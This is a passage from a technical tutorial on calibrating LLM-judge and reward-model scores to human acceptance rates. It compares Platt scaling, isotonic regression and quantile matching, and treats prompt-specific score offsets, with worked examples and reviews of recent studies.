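If the grader already outputs a probability $p$, the usual input is its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that the map can leave a well-calibrated grader unchanged. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, point out that the same formula works for outcomes between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled rating. They also study a simpler map, a straight line fitted by least squares. In the example, the line predicts 0.039, 0.218, 0.397, 0.577 and 0.756. It also preserves the mean,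 but it can predict values below 0 or above 1 for extreme scores. In their benchmark experiments, they clip its predictions to the range of the labelled outcomes, which can shift the mean.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, a temperature $T$ that stretches or shrinks a score $z$ that is meant to be a log-odds:

$$f(z) = \sigma(z/T)$$

A temperature above 1 pulls all predictions towards 0.5, which helps when a neural network is overconfident. Temperature scaling assumes that a score of zero means even odds. The best fit guarantees only that $\sum_i z_i\,(Y_i - f(z_i)) = 0$, so the residuals need not average zero.

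Suppose an analyst treats the rating minus 3 as a log-odds. The best temperature for the 200 labels is 1.41, which gives predictions of 0.195, 0.330, 0.500, 0.670 and 0.805 for ratings 1 to 5. The mean prediction over the 200 labeled examples is 0.556, almost 10 points too high. At any temperature, the curve passes through 0.5 at a rating of 3. Adding an intercept solves the problem and turns the method into Platt scaling.

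The fixed point is useful when the score is a difference between two responses, because equal scores should then give a probability of 0.5. The symmetric curve that Sood fitted to pairs of responses is temperature scaling with $\beta = 1/T$. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it needs very few labels. It treats ties and scores outside the labelled range as Platt scaling does.

### Isotonic regression

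Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower expected outcome. Of all the maps that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled sample. The algorithm for finding it, pooling adjacent violators, is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Put the scores in order and compute the average outcome at each one. Responses with tied scores start as a single block.
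2. Find a block whose average is lower than that of the block before it, and merge the two. The merged block gets the average outcome of all its responses.
3. Compare the merged block with its neighbours, and keep merging until the averages never decrease.

In the example, the only violation is between ratings 2 and 3. Merging them gives 22 acceptances among 80 responses, or 0.275. This is above the 0.10 for rating 1 and below the 0.60 for rating 4, so the algorithm stops. If people had accepted 6 of the 20 responses rated 1, the merged 0.275 would have been below rating 1's 0.30, and the algorithm would have merged all three ratings, giving 28 acceptances among 100 responses, or 0.28.

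| Rating | Observed rate | Rescaled rating | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.195 | 0.093 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.330 | 0.196 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.369 | 0.275 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.670 | 0.583 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.805 | 0.770 | 0.80 |
| Mean over the 200 responses | 0.46 | 0.5875 | 0.556 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

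Isotonic regression groups adjacent scores into blocks and predicts each block's average outcome, so it preserves the labelled mean and is exactly calibrated on the labelled sample. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that no function applied to the fitted values can reduce the squared error on those labels. Platt scaling doesn't guarantee this, because it balances errors at one rating against errors at another.

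The two maps give the same value for the logging policy but can give different values for other policies. If a judge rated half of a target policy's responses 3 and the other half 4, the isotonic map would give a value of 0.4375 and Platt scaling 0.476. Almost all of the difference comes from the predictions at a rating of 3. The isotonic map has the smaller squared error, 0.193 compared with 0.197, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because no other non-decreasing map can have a smaller squared error on the labels used to fit it. A fair comparison requires labels that were not used to fit either map.

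Having few labels hurts isotonic regression more, especially at the ends of the scale. The prediction of 0.10 for a rating of 1 depends on two acceptances among 20 responses, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.03 to 0.30. With 20 labels in total, only about two responses would have a rating of 1. If the true acceptance rate were 0.10, people would reject both of them 81 per cent of the time, and the map would then predict an acceptance probability of zero for that rating.

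The problem is worse for reward models, whose scores are seldom tied. If the five lowest-scoring responses are all rejections, each gets a prediction of exactly 0. In their benchmark experiments, van der Laan and van der Laan therefore group the labels into bins of at least ten before fitting. In their theory, the squared error of the fitted map generally shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, so eight times as many labels reduce it by a factor of four. With a two-parameter curve of the right shape, the same increase would reduce it by a factor of eight.

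Isotonic regression determines the map only at the labelled scores. Van der Laan and van der Laan draw straight lines between neighbouring scores and keep the map flat beyond the lowest and highest. If two ratings of the same response average 3.5, this rule gives a probability of 0.4375. The flat ends avoid the unsupported certainty of Platt scaling, but scores above the highest labelled one cannot raise the predicted probability, even if the outcomes are better.

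Gaps between labeled scores can matter as much as the ends of the score range. In the earlier example of policies A and B, isotonic regression with interpolation would make the same error as the straight line, because there were no labels between −1 and 4. Platt scaling would avoid this error, but only because the true curve in that example was a sigmoid.

Isotonic regression assumes a rising curve, so if people dislike the responses that a judge rates highest, it flattens the top of the curve and hides the decline. If a score falls as quality rises, as a count of errors does, the analyst has to reverse its sign first. Platt scaling doesn't need this step because it can fit a negative slope.

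### Adding response length

Judges often give longer responses higher scores regardless of quality. Suppose people accept 80 per cent of the short responses that a judge rates 4 and 40 per cent of the long ones. A map that uses only the rating must give both the same prediction. That prediction will be right on average for the mix of lengths in the labelled sample, but too low for short responses and too high for long ones.

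Landesberg and Narayan deal with this in two stages. First, they predict the outcome from the score and the response length together, using splines (smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces) and a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. This gives each response a number, called an index, that rises and falls with the predicted outcome but needn't be on the right scale.

The analyst then ranks the labelled responses by their index, giving tied responses the average of their ranks. An isotonic regression of the outcomes on these ranks gives the final predictions. For a new response, the analyst computes the index, finds its place among the labelled ranks and uses the fitted value there.

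The two-stage map assumes that expected outcomes never fall as the index rises, but it allows them to fall as the judge's score rises. It can therefore represent a judge that gives its highest ratings to responses people dislike. Because the index also depends on length, the map can distinguish between responses that have the same score but different lengths. A map from the score alone cannot, which is a problem when a judge gives most responses the same score.

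The isotonic step keeps the mean prediction on the labelled sample equal to the mean label, regardless of how well the smooth model fits. It also limits errors outside the labelled range. A response far longer than any in the sample may get a nonsensical index, but its prediction can't fall outside the range of the fitted values. The prediction can still be badly wrong, because the index determines where the response ranks.

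Landesberg and Narayan found that adding response length as an input made their rankings of policies more accurate, measured against GPT-5's verdicts. The smooth model can also take other inputs, including properties of the prompt, which the next section covers. Each added input means more to estimate, so with a very small sample, the score is often the only input the map can use.

Some analysts ask the judge for several ratings of each response. In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model rate each response on several criteria in a single call, then train a small model on human labels to combine the ratings. On SummEval, a collection of human-rated news summaries, the combined ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with human judgements, compared with 0.60 for a one-dimensional map. An increasing function of a single score cannot improve the ranking of responses, because it preserves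 their order.

### What a more flexible map gains

When the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same population, the choice of map has little effect on the estimated average. Van der Laan and van der Laan simulated a distorted score with 400 labelled cases and 6,400 unlabelled ones. Straight-line, spline and isotonic calibration all had typical errors between 0.0164 and 0.0166, compared with 0.0172 for the prediction-powered estimator without calibration.

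They also tested the maps on a public set of human preferences between pairs of responses, using scores from several automatic graders to estimate each model's win rate. They repeatedly split the data into labelled and unlabelled parts. With 100 labels, the prediction-powered estimator had a mean squared error of 0.495 when it used the graders' raw scores, compared with 0.0014 for simply averaging the 100 labels. Some reward models' scores lie so far from the 0-to-1 scale that the correction term becomes extremely noisy.

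Straight-line calibration removed this noise but improved on using the labels alone by only 2.4 per cent. The improvement was 9.8 per cent on a second benchmark, where automatic checks decided which of two answers was correct. Calibration stopped the scores from making the results worse, but the graders' limited accuracy kept the benefit small.

A grader's scores can be informative but badly scaled, as in part of the second benchmark, where the reward model ArmoRM scored answers to mathematics problems. The share of correct answers rose from 7.8 per cent in the lowest of twelve score groups to 92 per cent in the highest. Platt scaling with 100 labels cut the squared prediction error on other answers from 0.468 to 0.202.

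Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, tests when a flexible curve starts to beat a straight line. The experiment used GPT-4 ratings of 1,700 responses in place of human ratings. Morandi simulated a second, stricter judge by distorting those ratings, adding noise and a bend that no straight line can correct. Morandi then trained a Bayesian linear map and a small neural network to undo the distortion, using either 100 or 1,500 labels, and compared them on 200 other responses.

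| Map | Labels | Error in the mean | Mean absolute error per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.035 | 0.356 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.041 | 0.359 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.076 | 0.340 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.039 | 0.320 |

Both maps removed most of the error in the mean with 100 labels. More labels did not reduce the straight line's error on individual responses, because two coefficients can't represent the bend, however precisely one estimates them. The neural network kept improving as labels were added. Morandi concludes that analysts should use the straight line with 50 to 100 labels and consider the network with 1,000 or more.

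The evidence for the network is weak. Morandi repeated the linear fits with 50 random seeds but ran the network with only one. With 100 labels, the network's advantage of 0.016 is smaller than the seed-to-seed variation in the linear results. The simulated judge's scores also had a correlation of almost 0.9 with the GPT-4 ratings. Most real judges agree much less with people, and the added noise makes a nonlinear relationship harder to detect.

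Morandi's linear map is useful for teams with many rubrics because it can fit a separate line for each rubric while pulling the lines towards their average. This lets data from the other rubrics inform the line for a rubric with only five labels.

For a judge with five possible ratings and a few hundred labels, isotonic regression is a sensible default. With fewer than about 100 labels, or a reward-model score that takes many values, Platt scaling is usually safer. If both seem reasonable, the analyst can compare their squared errors on held-out folds. If they fit about equally well but give clearly different values for a target policy, the labels do not determine the curve's shape over the range of scores that matters for that policy's value.

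### Quantile matching

Quantile matching gives the judge's scores the same distribution as the human outcomes. Let $F_J(s)$ be the share of labelled responses with a judge score of at most $s$, and let $F_H$ be the same function for the human outcomes. The map is

$$g(s) = F_H^{-1}\bigl(F_J(s)\bigr)$$

If $s$ is at the 30th percentile of the judge's scores, the map returns the 30th percentile of the human ratings. Educational testers have long used this method to put different exams on a common scale.

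The map assumes only that higher scores go with higher outcomes. It can't predict an outcome outside the range of the labelled ones. With few labels, it is less reliable because the estimates of the score and outcome distributions are poor, particularly at the extremes. When scores and outcomes vary continuously, the map preserves the labelled mean because the mapped scores have the same distribution as the labelled outcomes. Tied scores prevent an exact match, since all responses with the same score get the same predicted outcome.

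When outcomes are accept or reject, quantile matching maps each rating to 0 or 1 rather than to a probability. People rejected 54 per cent of the 200 responses. The judge rated 50 per cent of the 200 at 3 or lower and 80 per cent at 4 or lower. Quantile matching therefore turns ratings 1 to 3 into 0 and ratings 4 and 5 into 1. The mean of the mapped ratings is 0.50 instead of the observed acceptance rate of 0.46, because the 60 responses rated 4 must all get the same value. A policy whose responses were all rated 4 would get a value of 1, although people accepted only 60 per cent of the responses with that rating.

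The formula doesn't use the pairing of scores and outcomes. Shuffling the human verdicts among the 200 responses would destroy any relation between score and acceptance but leave the map unchanged. Morandi makes the same criticism. The map never decreases, so it can't reverse the order of two responses, and Morandi overstates the problem by adding that the method may send a high score to a low corrected score. The map does give the wrong change in acceptance probability for a given difference in score.

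### The comparison on five datasets

Despite these weaknesses, quantile matching came first in a large comparison that Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) report in *Quantiles, Not Points*. They used five datasets covering instructions, news summaries and conversations, with human ratings on a five-point scale. GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models judged the responses. For every combination of dataset, judge and rated quality, Subasic and colleagues held out 30 per cent of the data and fitted the maps on the rest.

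The winner was streaming quantile matching, which updates the two distributions after each new label. The paper's text gives the number of methods as fifteen and contradicts its own tables on some ranks. The tables list 17 methods, including these:

| Method | Rank | Mean absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming quantile matching | 1 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
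| Landesberg and Narayan's method | 7 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 54% |
| Straight line | 9 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 12 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling | 16 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |

The figures are medians over the held-out groups. The distance between distributions is how far, in rating points, the calibrated scores would have to move on average to match the human distribution. Isotonic regression increased this distance by 8.6 per cent relative to the raw scores, while streaming quantile matching reduced it by 28 per cent.

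In the same comparison, methods that fit all their labels at once reduced their mean absolute error by only 4.3 per cent when given ten times as many labels. Stopping after a fixed 100 or 200 labels worked better than five rules for detecting when a map had stopped improving. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of method, and all the methods did poorly on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric.

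Calibration left the median rank correlation with human ratings at 0.494, but it brought some weaker judges closer to stronger ones in absolute error. It closed about 84 per cent of that gap between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5, although neither model ranked responses much better or worse than before.

Streaming methods may have had an advantage in the ranking because the plots use each method's best checkpoint on the held-out data. A method that updates continually has many checkpoints to choose from, while one that fits all the data at once has a single result. Subasic and colleagues report that streaming quantile matching still ranked first when it had seen the same labels as the other methods.

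A more serious difficulty is that the measures can score a prediction better when it is further from the average outcome. At a rating of 4 in the 200-label example, where people accepted 60 per cent of responses, predicting 0.60 for every response gives a mean absolute error of 0.48, while predicting 1 gives 0.40. This happens because absolute error is smallest when the prediction is the median outcome, which here is the majority verdict.

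Over all 200 responses, quantile matching has a lower mean absolute error than isotonic regression (0.28 versus 0.386). The distribution of its predictions is also closer to that of the verdicts (a distance of 0.04 versus 0.288), because both contain only 0s and 1s. Squared error, which is smallest when the prediction is the mean outcome, is lower for isotonic regression (0.193 versus 0.28).

The consequences for value estimation are clearest when scores and outcomes are both normally distributed. If their correlation is $\rho$, the expected outcome at a given score is

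$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] = \mu_Y + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_S}\,(S - \mu_S)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations under the logging policy. Quantile matching gives the same formula without $\rho$. Suppose human ratings have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation is 0.5. A target policy raises the judge's average score by one standard deviation. If the relation between score and expected outcome stays the same, the human average should rise by half a standard deviation, to 4.0. Quantile matching predicts a whole one, and so a value of 4.5.

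If the correlation were zero, the judge's scores would be useless for predicting human ratings, but quantile matching would still predict 4.5. Held-out responses from the same policies can't reveal this error in the average, because both formulas give 3.5 when the judge's average score hasn't changed. Quantile matching suits a dashboard that should show a realistic spread of ratings. To estimate a policy's value, the analyst needs the expected outcome at each score, which Platt scaling and isotonic regression estimate directly.

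### Why calibrated scores bunch together

Predictions of the expected outcome vary less than the outcomes themselves. In the normal example, their standard deviation is $\rho$ times that of the human ratings, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the spread. Calibration can therefore make policies look more alike than their raw scores do.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on patient records from a public hospital in Johannesburg. The study required more than 10,000 evaluations, far more than its specialists could provide, so a jury of three language models scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on accuracy, alternative diagnoses, reasoning and patient safety. Panels of two specialists scored 330 diagnoses, 300 from language models and 30 from the doctors on the ward.

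The jury was about one point stricter than the panels. Bassett and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic map for each juror and each kind of score, twelve in all. They checked the maps by five-fold cross-validation and then refitted them on all 330 panel scores. After calibration, the average difference between jury and panels was zero. Isotonic regression always preserves the mean of the labels it is fitted to, so this zero is not evidence that the maps work on other diagnoses.

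The gap between the best and worst average scores fell from 29 to 13 per cent. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to the scale's upper limit, since the maps raised every score but could not go above 5. Two other causes probably contributed. The same gap is a smaller percentage of a higher score, and the jury's rank correlations with the panels, between 0.52 and 0.68, would reduce the spread even on a scale with no upper limit. GPT-5.1 stayed first on all four kinds of score.

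The average difference over all 330 diagnoses can be zero even when the differences for individual sources are not. If the maps underrated the 300 model diagnoses by 0.05 points and overrated the 30 ward diagnoses by 0.5, the errors would cancel. The study's comparison of models with ward doctors depends on such errors being small. The panels had also scored diagnoses from 23 language models, so the maps describe a broader mixture than the ten models in the final ranking.

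In Lyu and Thompson's study, cross-validated calibration largely removed the judges' average error against workers' ratings, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. Some of the unexplained variation is disagreement between workers. Even so, if a new policy raised the average score of a judge with that correlation by one standard deviation, a linear map would predict that human ratings improve by only 0.29 standard deviations.

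Some applications need the spread of human opinion as well as its average. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues compared how people and four language models distribute their judgements of the emotions in a text. Isotonic regression reduced the distance between the human and model distributions by up to 14 per cent, while a smaller model trained on human annotations roughly halved it. The language model with the smallest distance was closest because its predictions were cautious, and it did not match the pattern of human disagreement.

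## Making scores comparable across prompts

A calibration map that uses only the score gives the same prediction to every response with a score of 2, whatever the prompt. This makes sense only if a 2 on a coding question is worth as much as a 2 on a request for a poem. Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure that, because it leaves the prompt offset undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives a short proof. Take a reward model $r$, let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and define $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt, the offset cancels:

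$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Therefore $r$ and $r'$ have exactly the same loss on any set of same-prompt comparisons, however large.

A trained network still ends up with an offset for every prompt, as a by-product of its starting weights and how it generalises. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found signs of such offsets in 17 released reward models and LLM judges. They took 356 prompts from HelpSteer2, a public set of responses with human ratings, and split them at the median prompt length. All 17 graders gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.05 between the two halves, which could be chance. Ten of the graders had a clearly larger gap than the human raters.

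### When an offset cancels

An offset also cancels from the difference between two policies' average scores if both answer the same prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1} r' - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2} r'\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1} r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2} r\bigr]$$

A single policy's average score shifts by the average offset of its prompts. If the policies answer different prompts, these shifts don't cancel when the policies are compared, and a policy can look better because its prompts happen to get higher scores.

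Nonlinear maps are sensitive to prompt-specific offsets even when policies are scored on the same prompts, as Wang and colleagues point out for any nonlinear transformation of a Bradley-Terry score. Suppose policy C raises the log-odds of acceptance from 0 to 1 on half the prompts, and policy D raises them from 0 to 0.5 on the other half. On the prompts they improve, the acceptance rate rises by 0.231 for C and 0.122 for D. Now suppose the reward model adds 3 to every score on the prompts that C improves. The sigmoid is nearly flat between 3 and 4, so C's calculated gain falls to 0.029 and D looks like the better policy. Averaging the raw scores would rank the two policies correctly.

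Fixed score thresholds have the same weakness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that accepted 30 per cent of the responses to one group of prompts. The same thresholds accepted 26 to 35 per cent of the responses to a second group from the same dataset, and 46 to 60 per cent on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models tested. Offsets are only one possible reason, because the two datasets also differ in where the responses come from, who rated them and how. HelpSteer2 may also contain more good responses, since the average human rating of the accepted responses changed by no more than about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who relies on a fixed threshold should check the acceptance rate and the quality of the accepted responses whenever the prompts change.

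### How a calibrated map can miss half the gain

Suppose two types of prompt, A and B, are equally common. Every response has a quality of 0 or 1, and people accept half of the responses with quality 0 and 80 per cent of those with quality 1. The score equals the quality on type A and the quality plus 1 on type B. On both types, the logging policy produces each quality half the time. The target policy always produces quality 1 on type A and behaves like the logging policy on type B.

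| Prompt type | Quality | Score | Acceptance rate | Share of logging policy's responses | Share of target policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 25% | 50% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 25% | 25% |

Pooling the labels from both types gives acceptance rates of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 at scores 0, 1 and 2. The rate at score 1 is the average of the rates for good responses on type A and poor responses on type B. The map from scores to these pooled rates is perfectly calibrated on the logging policy's responses and gives the policy's correct value, 0.65.

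The target policy's true value is the average of 0.8 on type A and 0.65 on type B, which is 0.725. Three quarters of its responses score 1 and one quarter score 2, so the map gives

$$0.75 \times 0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.6875$$

The real gain over the logging policy is 0.075, but the map gives an estimate of 0.0375, half the real gain. The error comes from the responses that score 1. Two thirds of the target policy's responses with this score are good answers on type A, compared with half of the logging policy's, so people accept 70 per cent of them instead of 65. Labelling more of the logging policy's responses would only make the 0.65 estimate more precise.

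The three predictions lie on a straight line, so curvature isn't the cause. Within each prompt type, one extra point of score is worth 0.3 in acceptance, but the pooled line rises by only 0.15 per point. In general, when an analyst fits a straight line by least squares, the slope on pooled data is a weighted average of two slopes:

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = (1-\lambda)\,b_W + \lambda\,b_B$$

Here $b_W$ is the slope among responses to the same prompt, $b_B$ is the slope of prompts' average outcomes on their average scores, and $\lambda$ is the share of score variance that lies between prompts. In the example, $b_W$ is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is one half. The two types have the same average acceptance rate despite their different average scores, so $b_B$ is zero and the pooled slope is 0.15. Offsets cancel from the difference between two policies' scores, but they still reduce the slope used to convert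 that difference into a difference in acceptance.

An analyst can detect this problem in the logging policy's labels by computing the mean residual separately for each kind of prompt. In the example, the mean is +0.075 on type A and −0.075 on type B, but zero overall.

### Real differences between prompts

Some prompts get higher scores because models answer them better. Suppose people accept 50 per cent of responses scored 0, 65 per cent of those scored 1 and 80 per cent of those scored 2, regardless of prompt type. The scores and the pooled map would be the same as before.

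| What explains the higher scores on type B | Type A, score 0 | Type A, score 1 | Type B, score 1 | Type B, score 2 | Target policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An offset | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.725 |
| Better responses | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.6875 |

If type B really gets better responses, the pooled map's 0.6875 is correct. The analyst can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, so they need labels from both types and a record of which prompt each label belongs to.

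In the original HelpSteer dataset, where one annotator rated each response independently, 26 per cent of the variance in human helpfulness ratings lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested 18 reward models and judges on this dataset and found that 45 to 65 per cent of the variance in the scores lies between prompts. These scores therefore cluster by prompt more than human ratings do, but they also contain real information about prompts. When the researchers averaged scores over half of each prompt's responses and human ratings over the other half, the averages had correlations of 0.22 to 0.31, compared with 0.38 between human averages on the two halves.

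In HelpSteer2, the estimated human share is −0.01, which means average helpfulness hardly differs between prompts. The six main reward models have shares of 34 to 64 per cent. If people's average ratings are the same on every prompt, $b_B$ is zero and a pooled straight line would recover only $1-\lambda$ of a policy's gain, or 36 to 66 per cent.

The rating procedure may explain part of the difference between the datasets. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the responses to a prompt one after another, which may have encouraged them to rate each response relative to the others. Relative ratings contain little information about how absolute quality differs between prompts. Raters for a calibration sample should therefore judge each response against a fixed standard, preferably without seeing another response to the same prompt.

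### Subtracting a reference score

The simplest remedy is to subtract a reference score for the same prompt, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for training language models. For harmlessness, their reference was a variation on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before training and used them to estimate the 85th percentile of the scores. To estimate a policy's value, an analyst can subtract the average score of several responses from a reference policy, such as the logging policy, and fit the calibration map to the result:

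$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \bar r_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

In the example, the logging policy's average score is 0.5 on type A and 1.5 on type B. After centring, which subtracts these averages, poor responses score −0.5 and good ones 0.5 on both types. The calibration map then assigns a probability of 0.5 to poor responses and 0.8 to good ones, and the target policy gets its correct value of 0.725.

Centring also removes real differences between prompts. If type B really gets better responses, the centred map predicts 0.575 at −0.5 and 0.725 at 0.5, which is too high for type A and too low for type B. The target policy's estimated value is still correct at 0.6875, because the two types are equally common and an extra point of score raises the outcome probability by the same amount on both, so the errors cancel. They would not cancel with a different mix of types. On type B prompts alone, the logging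 policy's true value would be 0.725, but the centred map would give 0.65.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much quality is lost by centring scores before using them to choose responses across prompts. Six reward models scored 1,512 human-rated responses, four for each of 378 HelpSteer prompts. For each reward model, they kept the top-scoring 30 per cent of responses and averaged their human helpfulness ratings, which run from 0 to 4. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of 12 separately generated responses to the same prompt.

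Responses selected by raw score had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for choosing at random and 3.73 for choosing by the human ratings. Centring lowered the average for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It also lowered the average for two commercial judges, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Centring doesn't change the order of responses within any prompt, so the whole loss comes from selecting responses from prompts with worse responses. For the most affected reward model, centring replaced half of the selected responses. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31, and their replacements averaged 2.65. Centring discarded the information about quality in the prompts' average scores. Noise in the reference average can add to the loss. When the researchers centred on other rated responses to the same prompt, the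 loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points with one such response and 0.14 to 0.21 with three.

The result mostly held for outcomes other than human ratings. On instructions with automatic compliance checks, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries, scored by how many of the reference summary's facts they contained, centring made results worse for five of the six models, though one of those declines was small enough to be due to chance. The sixth model's results barely changed.

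These experiments are only indirectly relevant to estimating a policy's value, because choosing responses is a different task. In the case where type B really gets better responses, choosing the top quarter by raw score gives an acceptance rate of 0.8. Centred scores give 0.725, because good responses on the two types get the same centred score, but the centred map still estimates the target policy's value correctly. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so a scorer can select very well even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

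In a smaller test that comes closer to policy evaluation, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski randomly assigned five language models to four mixes of prompts, so that different models could face different prompts. They then ranked the models by average score. Over 20 such assignments, the ranking differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts between 0 and 12 times, depending on the reward model. Centring did not clearly improve agreement with a ranking by Llama-3.1-70B, which stood in for people. Giving every policy the same prompts avoids ranking errors caused by differences in prompts.

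### Ranking a response among reference responses

A response's rank among reference responses to the same prompt can replace its score. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use this to prepare rewards for training. The method draws $K$ responses $z_1, \dots, z_K$ from a reference policy and computes the share of them that the new response beats, counting a tie as half:

$$\hat C(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) > r(x,z_i)\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) = r(x,z_i)\}\Bigr)$$

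A response that scores higher than 70 of 100 reference responses to the same prompt gets a rank of 0.7. Balashankar and colleagues call this a "calibrated reward", but it involves no human outcomes. If people accept 90 per cent of responses to easy prompts and 20 per cent of responses to hard ones, the median response to either kind of prompt still gets 0.5, so the analyst has to fit a map from ranks to the probability of acceptance.

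Ranks stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt. They therefore correct for a grader that uses a narrow range of scores on some prompts and a wide range on others, whereas centring corrects only for offsets. Balashankar and colleagues plotted scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation varied considerably from prompt to prompt.

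When scores have no ties, the reference policy's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. A target policy's average rank is then its win rate against the reference policy, according to the reward model's scores. In the two-type example, with the logging policy as the reference, poor responses have a rank of 0.25 and good ones 0.75 on both types. A map fitted to these ranks gives the target policy the correct value of 0.725.

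The ranks discard how far apart the responses' scores are. A response that scores slightly higher than every reference response gets a rank of 1, and so does one that scores much higher. If two target policies beat all the reference responses on most prompts, their ranks will barely distinguish them. The labelled sample will also contain few responses with such high ranks if it comes from the reference policy.

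A rank from a finite sample is also noisy. Balashankar and colleagues give a bound on the error: with probability at least $1-\delta$, no response to a prompt has an estimated rank further from the true one than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

With 95 per cent confidence, the error in an estimated rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.14 with the 100 reference responses used and 0.39 with 12. Averaging ranks over many prompts largely cancels independent errors. But a curved map from ranks to predictions can turn symmetric errors into a bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

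Their training experiments provide no evidence that ranks improve estimates of human acceptance, because the "true" rewards came from a larger language model rather than from people. That model's choices matched human preferences about 77 per cent of the time on the datasets used.

### Giving the reference mean its own weight

An analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether differences between prompts are real. The map can take the reference mean as a separate input, so that human labels determine how much it counts:

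$$\hat Y = a + b_W\,\bigl(r(x,y) - \bar r_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr) + b_B\,\bar r_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Setting $b_B$ to zero gives the centred map, and setting it equal to $b_W$ gives a map on the raw score. In the example with an offset, the labels give $b_W = 0.3$, $b_B = 0$ and $a = 0.65$. If the responses to type B are actually better, the labels give $b_W = b_B = 0.15$ and $a = 0.5$. The same formula gives the correct value in both cases.

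For two policies on the same prompts, the reference mean cancels, and the estimated difference is the within-prompt slope $b_W$ times the difference in average scores. The analyst needs a good estimate of $b_B$ to report a level for a new set of prompts, and that requires labels from many different prompts. Ten labels on each of 20 prompts provide only 20 reference means, however accurate the ratings are.

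The analyst should use the same number of reference responses, from the same policy and with the same settings, when fitting the map and when applying it. A labelled response should not count towards its own reference mean, because it would pull that mean towards its own score. If the relation between scores and acceptance is curved, the analyst can add the reference mean to the first stage of Landesberg and Narayan's two-stage map, alongside the score and the response length. Prompt category can also be an input, or the analyst can fit a separate map for each category if every category has enough labels.

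Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted the linear formula on one group of HelpSteer prompts and tested it on another. The responses it selected were rated between 0.011 points lower and 0.018 points higher than those selected by raw scores. They conclude that none of their reference-based maps clearly improved on raw scores. Raw scores already selected good responses on that dataset, so there was little to gain. The formula can help more where offsets are large and average human ratings barely differ between prompts, but they did not test it on such a dataset.

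A single weight on the reference mean can't correct every offset. Hard prompts with a large positive offset can have the same average score as easy prompts with none, so the formula corrects both by the same amount. Correcting for prompts also doesn't help if a new policy changes its style in a way that affects the grader but not people. Checking residuals for recognisable groups of prompts is still useful after adding the reference mean.

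### Training on absolute ratings

Developers who train their own reward model can deal with offsets during training. If people rate individual responses, the model can learn to predict the ratings $h$ directly. For a group of $n$ responses to one prompt, with errors $e_j = r_j - h_j$, the squared-error loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

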